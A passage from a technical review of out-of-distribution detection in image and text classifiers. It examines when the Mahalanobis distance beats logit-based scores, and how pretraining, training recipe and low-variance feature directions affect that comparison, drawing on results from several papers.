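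However, MD also beats MSP on the ResNets, usually by more than on ViT-B/16. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, MD leads by 3.6 points on ViT-B/16 and 6.4 on the larger ResNet. With CIFAR-10, it leads by 0.7 points on ViT-B/16 and more than nine on both ResNets. MD's lead is smaller than on ViT-B/16 only for the smaller ResNet on CIFAR-100, at 0.6 points, so only that result fits the idea that distance scores need a transformer.

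Fort and colleagues took the Mixer result as further evidence that pretraining helps transformers and Mixers more than it helps BiT. The experiment can't establish that, because it includes no version of these models without pretraining. Each family also had its own training recipe.

Longer fine-tuning and larger models also improved detection. Across checkpoints saved while fine-tuning ViT-B/16, AUROC rose with CIFAR-100 accuracy, and larger transformers followed roughly the same relationship. The larger ViT-L/16 reached 94.7% accuracy, with an AUROC of 98.0 for MD and 94.3 for MSP. This 3.7-point lead for MD was nearly the same as on ViT-B/16.

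The team also checked whether pretraining needs labels. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 that had been pretrained without labels using DINO (on ImageNet-21k, according to the paper), and it reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100. For a fair comparison, they stopped fine-tuning the supervised ViT-B/16 early, at 88.7%.

| Pretraining of ViT-B/16 | Accuracy | MD | MSP | MD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, no labels | 89.0 | 88.8 | 81.3 | 7.5 |
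| Supervised, stopped early | 88.7 | 93.1 | 88.8 | 4.2 |
| Supervised, full fine-tuning | 91.0 | 95.5 | 91.9 | 3.6 |

Pretraining with labels improved MD by about four points and MSP by almost eight. Labels, if anything, shrink MD's lead over MSP, so they don't explain why MD does better.

All of these comparisons use MSP, the weakest of the common logit scores on pretrained models. In a further experiment, the same researchers fine-tuned a ViT on ImageNet-1k and used Places365, a set of scene photographs, as OOD data. MaxLogit scored 89.4, compared with 87.4 for MD and 82.8 for MSP. This result comes from one model and one test set, but it was an early sign that a pretrained transformer's logits can contain more useful information than MSP uses.

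One of the paper's results comes from outside vision. The task was to recognise ten classes of bacteria from short DNA sequences and to flag classes that biologists discovered later. MD scored below MSP on a convolutional network without pretraining (64.8 against 65.8), but above it on a transformer pretrained on unlabelled sequences (77.5 against 73.5). Both the architecture and the pretraining changed, so we can't tell which of the two put MD ahead. The team also used OOD validation sequences to choose the best checkpoint for each detector.

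### The same network with and without ImageNet-21k

The 44-model comparison by Müller and Hein allows a more direct test, because ten of its networks appear both with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. The table shows FPR95, averaged over the five OOD sets, for the five base-size pairs. A positive lead means MD does better than MaxLogit.

| Network | MaxLogit, without | MD, without | Lead | MaxLogit, with | MD, with | Lead |
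|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 70.2 | 54.2 | 16.0 | 37.3 | 33.6 | 3.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 59.5 | 46.3 | 13.2 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 4.0 |
| SwinV2-B | 60.5 | 47.9 | 12.6 | 35.3 | 41.6 | −6.3 |
| DeiT3-B/16 | 64.4 | 51.5 | 12.9 | 52.0 | 39.8 | 12.2 |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 60.1 | 49.6 | 10.5 | 34.6 | 25.7 | 8.9 |

Pretraining lowers MD's FPR95 on all five models, by 6 points on SwinV2-B and by 24 on the augreg ViT. It lowers MaxLogit's FPR95 by even more, so MD's lead shrinks on each one and disappears on SwinV2-B.

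Some of the pairs differ in more than the pretraining data. The pretrained SwinV2-B takes 384-pixel images and its partner takes 256-pixel images, and the ConvNeXtV2-B pair has a similar mismatch. Both versions of ConvNeXtV2-B also began with label-free pretraining. The ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16 pairs are more closely matched, and they show the same pattern.

MD's lead shrank on eight of the ten pairs. It grew on ConvNeXtV2-T, from 3.5 to 6.1 points, and on DeiT3-S, from −0.2 to 4.2. These are the smallest models in their families, but the lead shrank on the small augreg ViT, from 10.7 to 5.0.

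Averages over all ten pairs help to explain the shrinking lead:

| Score | FPR95 without ImageNet-21k | FPR95 with ImageNet-21k | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 60.8 | 47.6 | 13.2 |
| MaxLogit | 60.8 | 39.8 | 21.0 |
| GEN | 52.0 | 35.9 | 16.1 |
| MD | 49.4 | 34.8 | 14.6 |

Without ImageNet-21k, MaxLogit is no better than MSP, so the overall level of the logits, which MSP ignores, adds nothing useful on average. With ImageNet-21k, MaxLogit is eight points better than MSP. Energy also depends on this level and shows the same change more strongly. Its FPR95 on ConvNeXt-B is 90.9 without ImageNet-21k, close to random guessing, and 40.1 with it.

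Part of MD's large lead on models without this pretraining therefore comes from a failure of MaxLogit. The logits of these models still contain useful information, since GEN, which uses only the softmax probabilities, comes within three points of MD. On the pretrained versions, GEN comes within about one point. MD's lead over MSP hardly changes, at 11 points without ImageNet-21k and 13 with it. So whether pretraining appears to favour distance scores depends on which logit score they are compared with.

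The same pairs also allow a comparison of architectures. Among the five base-size networks without ImageNet-21k, MD's FPR95 varies by only eight points, and the best result belongs to a convolutional network, ConvNeXtV2-B. With ImageNet-21k, ConvNeXtV2-B is again the best, at 25.0 against 25.7 for the augreg ViT, and it is also slightly ahead on NINCO, at 30.3 against 31.3. This is good evidence that MD can do very well without a transformer, but only weak evidence that convolutional networks are better, because ConvNeXtV2-B's larger input images may help it.

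For small-image tasks, ImageNet-1k already counts as large-scale pretraining. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, Müller and Hein found that MD had an FPR95 of 40.1 on a small SwinV2 pretrained on ImageNet-1k alone. That is lower, and so better, than on DeiT3-S and ConvNeXt-T, which were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and far lower than the 76 or more on small ResNets without pretraining. Here, having some pretraining rather than none seems to make a much larger difference than using ImageNet-21k rather than ImageNet-1k, although the networks differ in other ways.

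### One architecture and one dataset, but different recipes

The 44 models include five ViT-B/16 networks that were all pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. They differ mainly in training recipe. In the table, "original" means the recipe from the first vision transformer paper, and MIIL and DeiT3 are later recipes. All scores are FPR95 over the five OOD sets.

| Recipe | ImageNet-1k accuracy | MaxLogit | GEN | KNN | MD |
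|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| augreg | 84.5 | 34.6 | 36.5 | 54.3 | 25.7 |
| original | 81.8 | 33.1 | 38.4 | 38.6 | 30.9 |
| DeiT3 | 86.7 | 52.0 | 39.0 | 40.2 | 39.8 |
| MIIL | 84.3 | 38.8 | 38.3 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| augreg2 | 85.1 | 47.5 | 42.9 | 47.5 | 54.2 |

MD's FPR95 varies by 28.5 points across these recipes, about twice the average improvement from adding ImageNet-21k. GEN's varies by only 6.4 points. Which score does better also depends on the recipe. MD is 12 points ahead of MaxLogit with DeiT3 and 8 points behind it with MIIL.

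The augreg and augreg2 models are the most informative pair because they share the same pretrained weights. According to Müller and Hein, they differ only in the learning rate (the size of each training step) and data augmentation used for fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k. This difference takes MD from the best result in the table to the worst. Its FPR95 on NINCO rises from 31.3 to 69.8. MaxLogit also gets worse, by 13 points over the five sets, while KNN improves by 7 and accuracy rises slightly.

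The two ViT-B/16 models had the same pretraining, so the large difference between them comes from the last stage of training. Pretraining data, including any OOD classes among the 21,000, can't explain it because both models saw the same images. The augreg2 features vary much more in length, which is a likely reason MD fails.

### A study of 296 vision transformers

Comparing a few published models leaves many settings uncontrolled. In *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, Müller and Hein (2024) used two public collections of models whose settings vary systematically. The first contributed 222 base-size transformers, trained on ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k with different augmentation, dropout and weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small). All were then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k for 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 or 0.03. The second contributed 74 models that started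 from CLIP.

Each model was tested on NINCO and on the 17 sets of simple artificial images that Bitterwolf and colleagues introduced. A useful detector should flag images from both, and the artificial ones should be easier.

The best results on NINCO came from MD after ImageNet-21k pretraining, with an FPR95 as low as 28.5. The published results cover 27 ViT-B/16 checkpoints with this pretraining, each fine-tuned at both learning rates. MD beat MaxLogit on NINCO on all 54 fine-tuned models, by at least 4.8 points. MD won much more consistently here than in the mixed collection of 44 models, which suggests that this family of recipes suits MD unusually well.

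The next table averages the results for those 54 models by weight decay in pretraining and learning rate in fine-tuning.

| Weight decay | Learning rate | MaxLogit, NINCO | MD, NINCO | MD, artificial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 49.2 | 37.9 | 51.7 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 51.0 | 36.4 | 24.3 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 47.8 | 38.0 | 57.6 |

Both settings have modest effects on NINCO. The smaller learning rate improved MD for 25 of the 27 checkpoints, but only by about three points on average. It made MaxLogit slightly worse.

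On the artificial images, MD's performance depends heavily on the learning rate and weight decay. With the larger weight decay and the smaller learning rate, its FPR95 was at most 1% on all 14 models. Tripling the learning rate to 0.03 raised the average above 50%, and MD's FPR95 was at least 27% on every model fine-tuned at that rate. With the smaller weight decay and the smaller learning rate, MD almost solved the task on five of the 13 models and failed badly on the other eight. MaxLogit's FPR95 was at most 2.3% on all 54 models.

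These failures barely show in a classifier's accuracy. At the smaller learning rate, one checkpoint reached 84.5% on ImageNet-1k, and MD accepted none of the artificial images. At the larger rate, the checkpoint reached 83.9%, and MD accepted 48% of them.

The learning rate probably doesn't fully explain why MD does worse on augreg2 than on augreg. Tripling it in this study never worsened MD on NINCO by more than about 10 points, but the gap between augreg and augreg2 is 38.5 points. The changed augmentation may also matter, or the two models' learning rates may have differed by more than a factor of three. Raising the learning rate and switching to augreg2 do have similar effects on artificial images, where MD fails on 16 of the 17 sets with augreg2.

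Models trained on ImageNet-1k alone also had a lower FPR95 on NINCO with MD than with logit scores. Strong augmentation improved their accuracy and their detection of NINCO images. But many failed on the artificial images, some with an FPR95 above 65%, and few did well on both NINCO and the artificial images. RMD worked slightly better than MD on these models.

Based on these results, Müller and Hein recommend pretraining on ImageNet-21k with the larger weight decay, picking the checkpoint with the highest pretraining accuracy, and fine-tuning it with a small learning rate. Once the weight decay and learning rate are right, pretraining accuracy is a fairly good guide, with a rank correlation of −0.72 with MD's FPR95 on NINCO. Otherwise it is not enough, because high accuracy doesn't protect a model from a learning rate that is too large.

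### Before and after fine-tuning

MD uses only features, so it can be run on a pretrained checkpoint that has no ImageNet-1k output layer. Müller and Hein ran it on all 27 checkpoints before fine-tuning. Its FPR95 on NINCO ranged from 38.6 to 86.8, and the lowest value was below MaxLogit's on any of the 54 fine-tuned models.

Weight decay matters much more at this stage. The average was 51.1 with the larger value and 70.2 with the smaller one. Fine-tuning then improved MD on every checkpoint at both learning rates, in one case from 84.4 to 30.9, and removed most of the difference.

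Müller and Hein suggest that a larger weight decay during pretraining gives the feature space a helpful structure, and that a small learning rate during fine-tuning preserves it. This fits the NINCO results but doesn't fully explain those on the artificial images. Before fine-tuning, every checkpoint did badly on these images, with an FPR95 between 46% and nearly 100%. If a small learning rate only preserved the pretrained structure, FPR95 would have stayed high. Instead, MD's FPR95 fell almost to zero whenever a small learning rate was combined with a large weight decay. Fine-tuning must therefore create part of the structure that MD relies on, and a larger learning rate somehow interferes with this.

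A visualisation in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* is consistent with this. It projects the features of two CIFAR-100 classes and one OOD class from CIFAR-10 into two dimensions. A ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k already separated the classes, but MD gave the OOD class a clearly higher score only after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. A plot of three classes in two dimensions proves little by itself, and the results for the 27 checkpoints are much stronger evidence.

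### Does CLIP pretraining ruin the Mahalanobis distance?

MD failed on the 74 models that started from CLIP. Müller and Hein report that MD and similar feature-based scores commonly had an FPR95 above 90%, while MaxLogit and other logit scores worked much better. Averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models, which can raise accuracy, did not consistently help. Müller and Hein suggest that CLIP's training objective, which compares images and captions by the angle between their vectors, produces a feature space that doesn't suit MD.

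Their later comparison of 44 models makes that explanation hard to accept in general. It includes four transformers pretrained on image–caption pairs, and MD fails completely on none of them:

| Model | Labelled training after pretraining | MaxLogit | MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-12k, then ImageNet-1k | 37.2 | 43.2 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | ImageNet-12k, then ImageNet-1k | 26.5 | 28.2 |
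| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-12k, then ImageNet-1k | 27.7 | 27.1 |
| SigLIP, 400 million parameters | ImageNet-1k | 41.8 | 28.8 |

One difference is the extra training on ImageNet-12k, a labelled collection with about 12,000 classes, whereas the 74 earlier models went straight from CLIP to ImageNet-1k. This extra stage can't be necessary for MD to beat MaxLogit, because MD wins by 13 points on SigLIP, which also went straight to ImageNet-1k. A long stage of classification might still reorganise the features as supervised pretraining does.

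Model size might also matter. On the three CLIP models, MD goes from 6 points behind MaxLogit on the base-size network to slightly ahead on the largest. SigLIP is also a large model, but it has a different loss function and pretraining data, and the two groups of models had different fine-tuning recipes. Each of these comparisons changes more than one factor. The 74 models that showed the failure in 2024 all came from one project's fine-tuning runs, which is too narrow a basis for a conclusion about CLIP.

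### Frozen models at larger scale

In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (May 2026), Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil used no classifier. They fitted two detectors to the features of unlabelled ID data from frozen pretrained networks, and ran 59 combinations of model and task, 51 in vision and eight in language.

The simpler detector is a label-free version of MD. Without labels there are no class means, so it fits a single Gaussian to all the ID features and uses only the distance to its centre as the score. Apart from a small constant that stabilises the covariance matrix, this distance is the term that RMD subtracts from MD.

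The other detector, ReSCOPED, looks at the local shape of the feature distribution. It trains a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on the frozen features. From this model it estimates the gradient of the log-density and computes

$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert \nabla \log p(z)\rVert^2}{-\operatorname{tr}\,\nabla^2 \log p(z)}.$$

The numerator measures how steeply the log-density changes at $z$, and the denominator measures how sharply it curves. A detector then flags inputs whose value of $T$ is unusual among the ID data. For a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, the gradient is $-z$ and the denominator is $d$, so $T(z) = \lVert z\rVert^2/d$. The label-free MD is $\lVert z\rVert^2$, which differs only by the constant factor $d$. The two detectors can therefore disagree only when the features have some other shape.

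The main vision results use three sizes of DINOv3, a recent transformer pretrained without labels. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1k. Each cell gives the AUROC in percent, first for the label-free MD and then for ReSCOPED.

| Frozen model | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 against SSB-hard | ImageNet-200 against NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 86.4 / 86.4 | 71.4 / 61.7 | 70.0 / 61.2 |
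| DINOv3, base | 92.3 / 91.9 | 79.5 / 82.9 | 80.0 / 83.8 |
| DINOv3, large | 97.0 / 96.9 | 86.5 / 85.5 | 90.8 / 91.0 |

Both detectors work much better on larger models. On ImageNet-200, the average difference between them falls from 9.3 points on the small model to 3.7 on the base model and 0.5 on the large one. Which detector is better also changes with model size, and ReSCOPED is better on the base model. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as the pretrained features improve.

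In the score plots for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the ID data spread out more as DINOv3 grew, but the OOD images moved outward even farther, so both detectors could separate the two groups more easily. The convergence doesn't mean that large models produce Gaussian features.

Frozen features now score almost as well as some older fine-tuned ones. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, ReSCOPED reached 94.3 on the large DINOv3, while MD reached 95.5 on a fine-tuned ViT-B/16 in 2021. A fine-tuned ViT-L/16 from the same year reached 98.0. Fine-tuning is therefore no longer essential for a strong result, though it may still help.

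Newer pretraining makes little difference on the easier tasks. Over nine pairings of small-image datasets, the label-free MD averaged 97.8 on an ordinary supervised ViT-B/16 and 99.0 on the base-size DINOv3. Nearly all of that gap comes from two pairings with CIFAR-10 as ID data. DINOv3 scored 99.0 against SVHN and 92.3 against CIFAR-100, compared with 94.2 and 86.9 for the supervised ViT. On the other seven pairings, the two models were within 0.2 points of each other.

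The language experiments fit this pattern less well. On CLINC150, a set of user requests, some of which belong to no known category, the label-free MD rose from 79.1 on BERT, a language model from 2018, to 90.3 on the four-billion-parameter Qwen3, where ReSCOPED scored 90.0. On the other task, which separates film reviews from other kinds of text, the two detectors converged because ReSCOPED improved, from 80.2 on BERT to 94.9 on the largest Qwen3. The label-free MD scored 96.5 on BERT and 95.1 on the largest Qwen3.

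The study compares two detectors that both measure how unusual a feature vector is, and it tests no logit score on these networks, so it doesn't show that detector choice stops mattering in general. It also reports its vision results as AUROC, which can hide large differences on the stricter FPR95 metric.

In the 44-model comparison, the choice of detector still matters among the most accurate models. The most accurate is EVA02-L, a large transformer with 90.1% accuracy on ImageNet-1k. Its FPR95 is 19.7 with MD, 20.3 with GEN, 24.3 with MaxLogit, 25.8 with KNN and 27.0 with MSP, a fairly narrow range. On SigLIP, the next most accurate, MD, GEN and KNN all score between 28 and 29, but MaxLogit and MSP are at least 13 points worse.

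## What does the covariance matrix reveal that the logits miss?

MD and the logit scores use the same feature vector, so any advantage for MD must come from how it weights the parts of that vector. The shared covariance matrix sets those weights, which we can see by writing MD as a sum.

### One term for each direction

A covariance matrix for $d$ features has $d$ eigenvectors $u_1,\dots,u_d$, which are perpendicular directions of length one. Each has an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. For the shared covariance, $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training features around their class means along $u_i$. The usual order puts the largest eigenvalue first. The matrix and its inverse are then

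$$\Sigma = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i\,u_iu_i^\top, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\,u_iu_i^\top.$$

Putting the inverse into the formula for MD gives

$$\text{MD}(z) = \min_c \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\big(u_i^\top(z-\mu_c)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

Each term is the squared deviation from the class mean in one direction, divided by the variance in that direction. The directions in which the training data vary least therefore get the largest weights, which is why point B in the toy example had such a large MD.

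All directions, including those with low variance, contribute equally on average to the score of a training image. If we average a term over the training images, each measured from its own class mean, the numerator averages $\lambda_i$, so the term averages exactly 1 and the whole sum averages $d$. Nothing ties the deviations of OOD images to $\lambda_i$. A direction helps detection if their squared deviations are, on average, well above the training variance, which takes only a small absolute movement in a low-variance direction.

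### Directions that cannot change the class probabilities

The softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and $K-1$ of these differences determine the rest. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 512 features therefore has at least 503 independent directions in which the features can move without changing any class probability. A ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1k has 2,048 features and at least 1,049 such directions. MaxLogit and Energy also depend on the overall level of the logits, which removes at most one of these directions in either model.

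A base-size vision transformer has 768 features, fewer than the 999 differences between its logits, so it may have no such direction. *MahaVar* uses the same shortage of dimensions to explain why its score separates ID from OOD images less clearly on ImageNet transformers.

On such a transformer, the full set of 1,000 logits can retain all the information in the features. MaxLogit then loses information by keeping only the largest logit, and Energy does so by combining the logits into one number. Logit scores can therefore miss a change in the features either because the final layer removes it or because the score gives it almost no weight.

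### Which directions do the work?

Kamoi and Kobayashi studied a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as OOD data. A few of its 512 feature directions held almost all the variance, and the first nine held about 70% of the variance around the class means. SVHN images varied more than CIFAR-10 images even in directions where CIFAR-10 images varied very little.

They then split the directions into the first nine and the remaining 503, and used each group separately for classification and for detection. The table gives both results in percent.

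| Directions kept | Classification accuracy | AUROC, single Gaussian | AUROC, class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1 | 93.92 | 93.92 |
| 1 to 9 | 94.1 | – | 88.09 |
| 10 to 512 | 20.5 | 93.94 | 94.05 |

The last 503 directions are nearly useless for classification (guessing would give 10%), but they detect SVHN as well as the full set does. The first nine classify well but are worse at detecting SVHN. Plain Euclidean distance from the mean, which gives low-variance directions no extra weight, scored 89.33.

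The columns don't all refer to the same directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi ranked directions by the total variance of the features for the accuracy and single-Gaussian columns, but subtracted the class means before ranking them for the last column. For the last 503 directions, the 20.5% accuracy is therefore fairly compared with the single-Gaussian AUROC of 93.94. They did not report a single-Gaussian AUROC for the first nine directions, so the table doesn't show how well the nine directions that classify best would detect SVHN.

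On a typical training image, nine terms supply only about 9 of a total of 512, so removing them was unlikely to change MD much. The stronger evidence is that the other 503 directions can detect SVHN at all, even though they contain so little class information.

The single Gaussian ignores class labels, yet it matches the class-based score at 93.92. Much of this agreement follows from the algebra. Suppose we rescale the features so that the within-class variance is the same in every direction. Ten class means can then differ from one another in at most nine directions. In the other 503, every class has the same mean, so both distances add up identical terms. (RMD subtracts one distance from the other, so these shared terms cancel.)

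The two versions also performed similarly when the detectors combined several layers and perturbed the input, as long as Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned and tested them on the same kind of OOD data. Their scores were then within 0.8 points of each other across 18 combinations of network, training set and OOD set. The agreement did not hold when they tuned the detectors on one OOD set and tested them on another. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, detectors tuned on SVHN and tested on the scene photographs of LSUN scored 43.4 for the class-based version and 76.7 for the single-Gaussian version.

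Kamoi and Kobayashi's results suggest that MD's detection performance on these networks comes mostly from $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$, the part that the softmax discards, rather than from the classifier's confidence.

If so, MD and a confidence score should work well together. The researchers combined MD with ODIN, a version of MSP that divides the logits by a constant and slightly changes the input. On a DenseNet (another convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-100, again tuned on SVHN and tested on LSUN, ODIN scored 66.3, the single-Gaussian detector 71.6 and the combination 84.5. Combining the two helped in most other cases too, but on the CIFAR-100 ResNet, adding ODIN lowered the single-Gaussian result from 76.7 to 56.4.

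### The same test on pretrained networks

In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) ran a better-balanced version of this experiment. They used EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, to find defects in 15 categories of industrial products and materials. For each category, they fitted one Gaussian to the features of normal images, without retraining the network. The table shows the average AUROC for the layer that worked best.

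| Directions kept | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 272 | 96.7 |
| Those with the first 99% of the variance | 93.4 |
| Those with the first 95% of the variance | 87.1 |
| Those with the last 1% of the variance | 96.1 |
| Those with the last 0.01% of the variance (about 16) | 89.6 |

Using only about 16 directions, which contained one ten-thousandth of the variance, worked better than using Euclidean distance over all 272, which scored 82.9. The number of directions can't explain that result. However, the task was to find flaws in familiar objects, which is a different problem from recognising new classes.

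Rippel and colleagues suggest that pretraining might matter here because a network trained only on normal images is unlikely to learn features that hardly vary among them, while pretraining on varied images may supply those features. This is plausible, but the experiment used only pretrained networks, so it doesn't test the explanation.

The evidence from text is more mixed. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language transformer, on the 150 request categories of CLINC150. They plotted how much each direction contributed to a request's Mahalanobis distance, and OOD requests stood out mainly in the directions after the 150th. They did not find this pattern in RoBERTa before fine-tuning, or in a small convolutional network trained on the same task.

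MD beat MSP by about the same margin on both networks, scoring 98.4 against 97.1 on RoBERTa and 95.2 against 94.1 on the convolutional network. MD's advantage therefore evidently didn't depend on the pattern, although the pattern looks like a reason for MD to work better on fine-tuned transformers.

*MaRS* (2026), which proposes a Mahalanobis-based detector, measured OOD deviations relative to the ID variance on medical images. They were 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions as in the directions holding the first 90% of the variance. This difference is moderate, and the high-variance directions still contain plenty of signal.

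### One direction at a time in vision transformers

Janiak and colleagues examined individual directions in pretrained vision transformers. For each one, they subtracted the average ID term from the average OOD term:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\big[(u_i^\top(z-\mu_c))^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[(u_i^\top(z-\mu_c))^2\big]}{\lambda_i},$$

where $\mu_c$ is the nearest class mean. A positive $S_i$ means that OOD images deviate more than ID images in that direction. They also recomputed FPR95 with only the first directions, adding more in order of decreasing variance, and then with only the last ones.

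Which directions were useful varied by model. In some transformers, a few high-variance directions were enough to bring FPR95 close to its best value, while others needed most of the directions. In a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k and not fine-tuned, the best FPR95 came mainly from low-variance directions, as Kamoi and Kobayashi's results would suggest.

Yet MD works poorly on that model. Its FPR95, averaged over five OOD sets, is 53.2, compared with 35.7 for the version fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. RMD reduces the 53.2 to 39.8. So a strong signal in the low-variance directions is not enough to make MD a good detector.

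Strong separation in many directions doesn't guarantee better detection either. Janiak and colleagues compared two versions of BEiT v2, a transformer pretrained to fill in hidden patches of images. The version fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k had larger values of $S_i$ in many directions than the one fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k, but its FPR95 on NINCO was slightly worse, at 50.6 against 47.5. Over all five OOD sets, the ImageNet-1k version did better, at 40.2 against 43.6.

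This is because $S_i$ compares averages, while FPR95 depends on how the total scores spread around them. Suppose 100 directions have terms that average 1 for ID images and 2 for OOD images. If the features are Gaussian and the directions vary independently, high and low terms largely cancel out, so ID scores stay close to 100 and OOD scores close to 200. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images then wrongly accepts only about one OOD image in a thousand.

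Now suppose the terms rise and fall together. Let 90% of ID images score 80, the other 10% score 280, and every OOD image score 200. The ID and OOD averages are still 100 and 200, and every $S_i$ can stay the same. But accepting 95% of ID images now requires a threshold of at least 280, which also accepts every OOD image, so FPR95 is 100% even though the AUROC is 90%.

To study this spread, Janiak and colleagues split each score into two factors:

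$$\text{MD}(z) = \lVert z-\mu_c\rVert^2 \times \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{p_i}{\lambda_i}.$$

The first factor is the squared length of the deviation from the class mean. In the second, $p_i$ is the share of that squared length in direction $i$, so the factor is large when the deviation points mostly along low-variance directions. Both factors varied a lot among ID images, by amounts that differed between models. They usually moved in opposite directions and partly offset each other. (A summary of the within-class spectrum and the local dimension of the features tracked MD's performance across models.)

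Dividing by the variance also means that MD can miss OOD images that differ from the training images mainly along high-variance directions, because even a large shift there adds little to the distance. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) describes how unusual training images can inflate the variance in some directions and make MD less sensitive to OOD images there. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) hypothesises that colour changes fall along high-variance directions, which would explain why artefacts that look very different from the training images can be harder to detect than ones that look similar.

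### ViM: adding the missing part to the logits

If low-variance directions contain information that the logits miss, adding that information to a logit score should improve it. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) builds a detector that does this.

They first shift the origin of the feature space so that the logits need no constants $b_k$. They then find the $D$ directions in which the training features are most spread out, and call the space they span the principal space. The residual $r(z)$ is the length of the part of the feature vector that lies outside it. Finally, they multiply the residual by a constant $\alpha$, chosen so that it has the same average size as the largest logit on training images, and treat the result as the logit of an extra "OOD" class. The ViM score is the softmax probability of that class. It ranks images in exactly the same order as

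$$\alpha\, r(z) + E(z),$$

where $E$ is the energy. ViM is thus Energy plus a distance, and a high value suggests an OOD input. Unlike MD, the residual gives equal weight to every direction outside the principal space and no weight to those inside it. It also uses no class means.

Both parts of ViM can serve as detectors on their own, so it offers a fairly direct test of what the low-variance directions add. The table gives the average AUROC on four OOD sets for ImageNet-1k classifiers. The first three are convolutional networks and the last three are transformers.

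| Network | Energy | Residual alone | MD | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT ResNet-101 | 78.5 | 84.1 | 86.6 | 90.9 |
| RepVGG | 76.4 | 84.2 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| ResNet-50d | 71.1 | 87.0 | 88.3 | 89.2 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k | 94.9 | 92.9 | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| Swin | 87.8 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 94.1 |
| DeiT | 72.8 | 84.2 | 85.0 | 85.3 |

ViM has a higher AUROC than either the residual or Energy alone on all six networks, so the residual and the logits contain different information. The residual alone beats Energy on five of the six. The exception is the heavily pretrained ViT-B/16, where Energy is already very good and ViM improves on it by only 1.3 points. On the BiT network, which was trained on ImageNet-1k alone, ViM improves on Energy by 12.4 points.

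By FPR95, the result for DeiT is different. ViM wrongly accepts 70.0% of OOD images there and MD 73.2%, while MaxLogit accepts 64.5%.

The size of the gain also depends on the OOD images. On the BiT network, the residual scores 97.7 on Textures, compared with 81.1 for Energy, but only 76.8 on iNaturalist, where Energy scores 84.5. The average residual is 8.16 for Textures and 4.65 for iNaturalist, the largest and smallest of the four sets. Wang and colleagues suggest that the residual can't make the fine distinctions between classes that iNaturalist, a set of species photographs, requires. Another of the four sets, ImageNet-O, consists of images that its makers chose because they fool detectors. If those detectors relied on classifier confidence, this would put logit scores at a disadvantage.

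ViM's reliance on the logits hurts it when the logits are poor. Across the 21 models Janiak and colleagues tested, ViM's average FPR95 over the five OOD sets is 37.7%, lower than MD's 40.4%. But on NINCO, ViM averages 51.5% and MD 46.5%. The gap is especially large on an EVA02 transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, where MaxLogit accepts 75.5% of the NINCO images, ViM 71.0% and MD 41.8%.

### Splitting the features by class instead of variance

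Directions with low variance are often irrelevant to classification, but not always. *WDiscOOD* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) separates the features by their relevance to the classes instead. It rescales the features with the within-class covariance and finds the directions in which the class means differ most, using 1,000 directions for a ResNet-50 and 500 for a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k. In the remaining directions, it measures only the distance to the mean of all the training data.

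On the ResNet-50, these remaining directions averaged an AUROC of 86.6 over six OOD sets, the same as full MD to one decimal place, while MaxLogit scored 70.3. On the ViT-B/16, they scored 93.7, matching MaxLogit and half a point below MD. This extends Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding to large ImageNet classifiers, although the transformer's 268 remaining directions probably contain some differences between classes.

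The class-separating directions were better at detecting iNaturalist and two sets of scene photographs, and the remaining directions were better on Textures, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. A weighted sum of both did slightly better than MD, with 87.2 on the ResNet-50 and 94.4 on the transformer. iNaturalist is also far-OOD, so MD's strength on far-OOD data can't come only from directions that are irrelevant to classification.

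### Does this favour pretrained transformers?

These experiments show how MD can detect images that logit scores miss, but the same mechanism operates in convolutional networks, where it often matters more. Chen and colleagues also ran their detector without rescaling the features. Rescaling reduced FPR95 from 74.6 to 49.9 on the ResNet-50, but only from 32.2 to 26.5 on the ViT-B/16. The transformer's features already worked fairly well with ordinary distances, and its logits were also much better than the ResNet's.

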